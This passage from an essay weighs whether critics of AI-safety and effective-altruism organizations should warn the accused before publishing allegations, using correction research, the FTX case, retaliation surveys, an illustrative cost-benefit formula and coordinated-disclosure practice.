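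The experiment also couldn't test the main benefit of giving notice, which is that the writer may remove the false claim before anyone reads it. Brashier and colleagues say that ideally people would never see misinformation, because seeing a false headline even once makes it seem truer.

### From headlines to colleagues

A small professional community differs from a panel of online participants in ways that could make a reply more or less effective. Someone deciding whether to work for a safety organization has good reason to read the reply, and may know a person who was there. The participants in the exoneration study earned 25 cents each and had no reason to care about the scientist. But people in AI safety hear the same story from several friends, often from writers they trust, and the reply may take months. Walter and Tukachinsky found corrections less effective when people had heard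 the claim repeatedly, when it came from a credible source, and when time had passed before the correction.

Real corrections are also less clear-cut than experimental ones. In an experiment, the researcher announces that the claim is false, and it is. On a forum, the accused posts screenshots, the accuser disputes what they show, and no ethics committee rules on the matter. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found that corrections had a much weaker effect on real-world misinformation (r = 0.14) than on misinformation invented by researchers (r = 0.48). Experiments with fictional politicians may therefore make corrections look more effective than they are.

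Even a small leftover doubt can matter when someone is choosing between two similar people. A funder who has money for only one of two equally good proposals may turn down an applicant because of a faint memory of "some controversy", even without believing the accusation. The applicant will probably never find out that this was the reason.

A critic who turns out to be wrong can do more than the accused can to repair the damage. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. She should therefore put the correction at the top of her own post, in her own words, rather than leave the accused to explain it in the comments.

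### What years of silence cost

People who argue against waiting usually cite the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried was the best-known donor in effective altruism until the exchange filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) reports that, from 2018 on, people told leaders of the movement that Bankman-Fried was unethical, duplicitous and negligent as head of his trading firm, Alameda Research. TIME's sources said the leaders apparently dismissed the warnings. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) also traces the concerns to that year. It quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, as saying after the collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, that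 he had trusted him.

*Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, a response by one of the people who left Alameda in 2018, points out that they did not know about a fraud at FTX because FTX did not exist yet. They could not have had first-hand knowledge of the improper dealings between the two companies, though they might have known enough about Bankman-Fried's character to expect some kind of trouble. An honest post at the time could have said that several colleagues had quit because they found him careless and untrustworthy, but it could not have warned customers that their deposits were at risk.

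Such a post might still have done a lot of good. Employees, donors and grantees might have asked harder questions, and others with similar experiences might have come forward. Or it might have been ignored, since professional investors later put large sums into FTX after making their own inquiries. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Former staff have presumably made much the same complaints about other founders who turned out to be merely difficult to work for, but we hear less about those cases because magazines don't investigate them.

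The case is good evidence against leaving concerns in private conversations for years, but it provides very little evidence against giving a week's notice. About 200 weeks passed between the end of 2018 and FTX's bankruptcy, so giving Bankman-Fried seven days to reply would have taken about half a percent of the time available. Phoning him for comment instead of asking for a written answer would have been riskier than the delay, because he reportedly talked people out of their concerns.

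The harm from waiting also grew over those four years. Early on, few people outside Alameda depended on Bankman-Fried. In 2022 his philanthropic fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months, so with each additional week of silence, more people took jobs and started projects that depended on his money. A critic who decides to wait should therefore periodically reconsider that decision.

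### How often accusers suffer for it

Delay also gives the accused time to act against whoever is talking, though it is hard to say how often they do so. In a 2010 survey of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought they had been identified as the source said they had experienced reprisals or threats. In surveys of American workers by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit, about a fifth of those who reported misconduct in 2013 said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 79% in the 2020 survey. Retaliation is very unlikely to have become four times as common in seven years, so some of the increase probably came from changes in whom the surveys reached or what people counted as retaliation.

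Employees who expose major frauds under their own names often report retaliation. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. But these were serious cases at big companies, and they would not include employees whose managers quietly fixed the problem.

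None of these surveys covers critics of AI organizations, and none separates the effect of advance notice from the effect of speaking out at all. Only the risk that notice adds matters when deciding whether to give it. Suppose a source faces a 33% chance of retaliation if the post appears without notice and a 36% chance if the company gets a week's notice. Notice adds three percentage points, and the other 33 are a reason to think hard about publishing, whatever the timing. The added risk is larger if the source still works at the company and hasn't yet saved her documents, or if a court might stop her from using her evidence. It is close to zero if the accused already know who has been talking.

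### A rule for deciding whether to ask first

The considerations so far can go into one inequality. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose a critic has already decided that her evidence is good enough to publish, and is choosing whether to tell the accused first. Notice is worth giving when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *d* × *w* + *s* × *B*

The left side is the harm that notice can be expected to prevent. *p* is the chance that a damaging claim in the post is false, and *c* is the chance that a reply would expose the error before publication. *H* is the harm of publishing the false claim, excluding any harm that later corrections would repair.

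The right side is the expected loss from giving notice. Each week of waiting does harm *d*, and the critic waits *w* weeks. There is a probability *s* that notice stops publication or brings retaliation that would not otherwise have happened, and *B* is the loss if either occurs.

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *c* is 0.5 and *H* is 100 arbitrary units of harm. The left side is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 10. If waiting causes 2 units of harm a week, the critic waits one week, *s* is 0.03 and *B* is 100, the right side is 2 + (0.03 × 100), or 5. The left side is larger, so she should give notice.

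Now suppose the source still works at the company and the critic puts *s* at 0.15. The left side is still 10, but the right side is 2 + 15, or 17, so she should publish without warning. With the other numbers unchanged, that is true whenever *s* is above 0.08. In both cases, the decision depends far more on what the accused might do during the week than on the harm from the delay itself, though most of the argument on the forums has been about whether seven days is too long.

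In the formula, *p* and *c* are both tiny for a post that only quotes public documents accurately, so notice does little good. If the lab is releasing a dangerous model tomorrow, *d* may be so large that even a day's notice is too long, though an hour's might not be.

*p* is easy to underestimate for a long post. A critic who makes twenty independent claims and is 95% sure of each has about a 64% chance of being wrong about at least one. Many such errors would be trivial, and only those that would hurt somebody count toward *p*. But *p* can be high even when she is confident in the story as a whole, because a story can be right in outline and still falsely accuse someone of lying.

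The rule differs from the earlier comparison of odds, which a writer uses to decide whether her evidence justifies publishing at all. A critic whose evidence easily passes that test may still owe the accused a week to reply.

### When the accused ask for more time

If the accused ask for another week, the critic should make a new calculation, counting only the part of the risk in *s* that the extra week adds. The accused already know about the post and may know who the sources are, so they can threaten someone, hire a lawyer or destroy a file whether or not she agrees to the extension.

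Suppose she gave notice in a case where she put the total risk at 0.15, perhaps because her publisher required it. The first week has passed without incident, and she thinks a second week would add only 0.02 to the risk. The accused say that an engineer who is back on Monday can export the test log. She still thinks there is a 20% chance that a damaging claim is false and, if it is, a 30% chance that another week would expose the error. The benefit of waiting is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100, or 6, and the cost is 2 + 2, or 4. She should wait, even though on the same figures she should not have given notice in the first place.

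If the accused have sent only a general denial and can't say what they are looking for, the chance of learning anything might be 5%. The benefit of waiting then falls to 1, so she should publish.

| Decision | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a week's notice, with little added risk to sources | 10 | 5 | Give notice |
| Give a week's notice, with a high added risk to sources | 10 | 17 | Publish without notice |
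| Add a second week when the accused name a document | 6 | 4 | Wait |
| Add a second week when the accused offer only a denial | 1 | 4 | Publish |

Refusing the extra week in the Nonlinear case was a decision of this second kind, so the sources' general fear of retaliation mattered less than how much seven more days would have added to the risk. The added risk may not have been small, because a threat made during the first week is new evidence about what the accused will do in the second. But a critic who refuses more time for this reason should be able to say what she expects to happen in the extra week that could not have happened already.

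The accused may also ask for several extensions in a row. Each request may look reasonable by itself, but a critic who grants five one-week extensions has waited more than a month. Weighing what she expects to learn from each extension against the cost of delay gives some protection, since the most useful documents should arrive first and she should learn less each week. If the third week looks as promising as the first did, either the investigation was far from finished or the accused are holding evidence back.

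### Who fills in the numbers

A serious objection to this exercise is that the accuser chooses every number. After months of work she probably thinks her claims are true, which lowers *p*. She has heard the worst about the accused, so she expects them to lie (which lowers *c*) and to retaliate (which raises *s*). The harm *H* falls on people she has come to dislike, while much of *B* falls on her and her friends. In the low-risk example, believing that *p* is below 0.1 would be enough to excuse her from giving notice. The more overconfident she is, the more readily the rule lets her publish without asking the accused, when it should do nearly the opposite.

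The accused would estimate the numbers no better. A director who expects to be ruined will say that *H* is enormous and that nobody has any reason to fear him. Readers can't check either side's figures afterwards, because they rarely learn what would have happened if the critic had chosen differently.

The critic can write down her estimates before she contacts anyone, so that annoyance with the accused doesn't affect them. She can also ask a friend who doubts the story to estimate *p* and *c*, and she might consider whether she would accept the same estimates from someone about to accuse her own employer. If a slight change to one number would reverse the result, she should not treat the answer as settled.

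These habits still depend on her using them honestly. A default like the one Jason favored protects a community better. Under it, critics who skip notice must give a specific reason, such as a source who still works for the accused, and being sure they were right doesn't count. This default loses some accuracy in unusual cases and somewhat favors the accused, but accusers no longer have to make the estimate they are most likely to get wrong. Similar reasoning supports agreeing on the timing, or on how to approach the accused, before anyone is angry.

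### Deadlines borrowed from software security

Security researchers have had a similar argument with software companies for decades. If a researcher publishes a flaw at once, attackers can use it before the company fixes it, but if she waits for the company to say it is ready, she may never get to publish. Many researchers now follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw to the company privately and publish after an agreed or announced period.

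Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A company that is nearly finished can get another 14 days, but if attackers are already using the flaw, the normal deadline is 7 days. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 45 days as its default. The deadlines seem to work, since Project Zero reported in 2019 that companies had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws subject to it.

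Researchers have proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to AI. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, 2024) proposes an independent panel to settle disputes over whether a reported problem is a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard report forms, legal protection for outside researchers, and a center that would pass reports to every affected developer. Sharing reports this way matters because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

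Both proposals concern flaws in AI systems, where notice gives a company the chance to fix the problem. When the allegation is misconduct, notice can also give the accused the chance to destroy evidence, as when a manager learns that someone can prove he skipped a test. Ninety days would also be far too long for most questions about conduct, since the accused have to find records rather than rewrite a program.

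Groups that publish allegations can still adopt the practice of setting a deadline before knowing whom it will apply to. Project Zero gives Google's own products the same 90 days as everyone else's, so a company can't easily read hostility into the date. A group that regularly criticizes AI organizations could publish a policy giving them, say, seven days to answer ordinary allegations, fourteen for a long list of old ones, and one day when people are in immediate danger. It could allow a single extension for a named document.

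In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it announces which company received the report and when the deadline expires, without describing the flaw. A critic of an AI lab should be wary of copying this. People expect software to have bugs, so Project Zero's announcement does little harm. But announcing that a seven-person nonprofit has been sent questions about its director is damaging even before anyone has said what the questions are.

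### Letting somebody else ask

An intermediary can lower *s* while still giving the accused a chance to answer. The EA Forum's moderators already offer to contact the subject of a critical post, and a reporter or lawyer could do the same for a frightened source. The intermediary can also judge the reply more calmly, and won't be the person a charismatic founder tries to win over in a long, friendly call.

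The questions themselves can still reveal a source. If only three people knew that a lab had postponed its March test, an email asking about the postponement lets the lab narrow the source to those three, whoever signs it. An outside evaluator can sometimes avoid this by asking several labs the same question, such as when they ran the tests in their latest safety reports. The lab in question may suspect that someone has accused it, but it can't be sure, and the other labs need only a few minutes to answer.

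### Holding complaints until they match

Some people would speak if they knew they were not alone. *Information Escrows* (2012), by Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, proposes a system for them. Someone deposits a complaint with a trusted third party, who keeps it sealed unless another person files one against the same individual. Callisto, an American nonprofit, has used this idea for reports of sexual assault on college campuses since 2015.

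With escrow, nobody has to go first, so fewer people stay silent. And if each person wrote down her account before learning of the other, the accounts are much more likely to be independent.

How much an escrow helps depends on how many more people it persuades to come forward. Suppose a director has mistreated five employees, and each has a 20% chance of making an ordinary complaint. The chance that at least one complains is 67%. If each were equally likely to file with an escrow that needs two complaints before it releases any, the chance of getting two would be only 26%, so the escrow would do worse than an open inbox. But if the promise of secrecy raised each employee's chance of filing to 40%, the chance of getting two would rise to 66%, and the first complaint to reach anyone would arrive with a second one supporting it.

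Some allegations will never be matched by a second complaint. One engineer may have seen the only email about the March test, and an escrow would keep her complaint sealed while the lab released its model. She should be able to withdraw it or send it to a regulator at any time. In a very small organization, a match may also reveal both people, since the director can work out who was there. Two people could also coordinate false complaints, so whoever opens the complaints still has to ask the accused for their side. The critic must still choose how long to wait for an answer, because the escrow only determines when to start asking.

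### Publishing the documented part first

A critic can often publish part of her material before the rest. Suppose she can show from public pages that a lab promised to publish a test result by June and had not done so by September. She also has a source who says that managers suppressed the result because it was alarming. She can publish the missed promise today, with links, and hold back the source's claim until the lab has answered. People who rely on the test are then warned immediately, so each week of waiting for the lab's answer does less harm.

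This goes wrong if she publishes first and writes to the lab later. The lab learns from the short post that somebody is looking into the test, so she loses any advantage of surprise, but the lab hasn't had a chance to answer the more serious charge. She should help her source save documents first, then send the questions and publish the documented part on the same day.

She also has to keep the first post from hinting at the second. "The lab has not published the result it promised" is a complete claim that readers can check. Adding "and there is more to come" would invite them to imagine something worse than the source ever said, and Wegner's headlines suggest that many would. The sources in the Nonlinear case had the opposite worry, that readers would dismiss a short, cautious post, leaving the sources exposed for nothing. Splitting the material therefore suits documents that matter by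 themselves. If all she can prove today is trivial, she would do better to wait a week and publish everything together.
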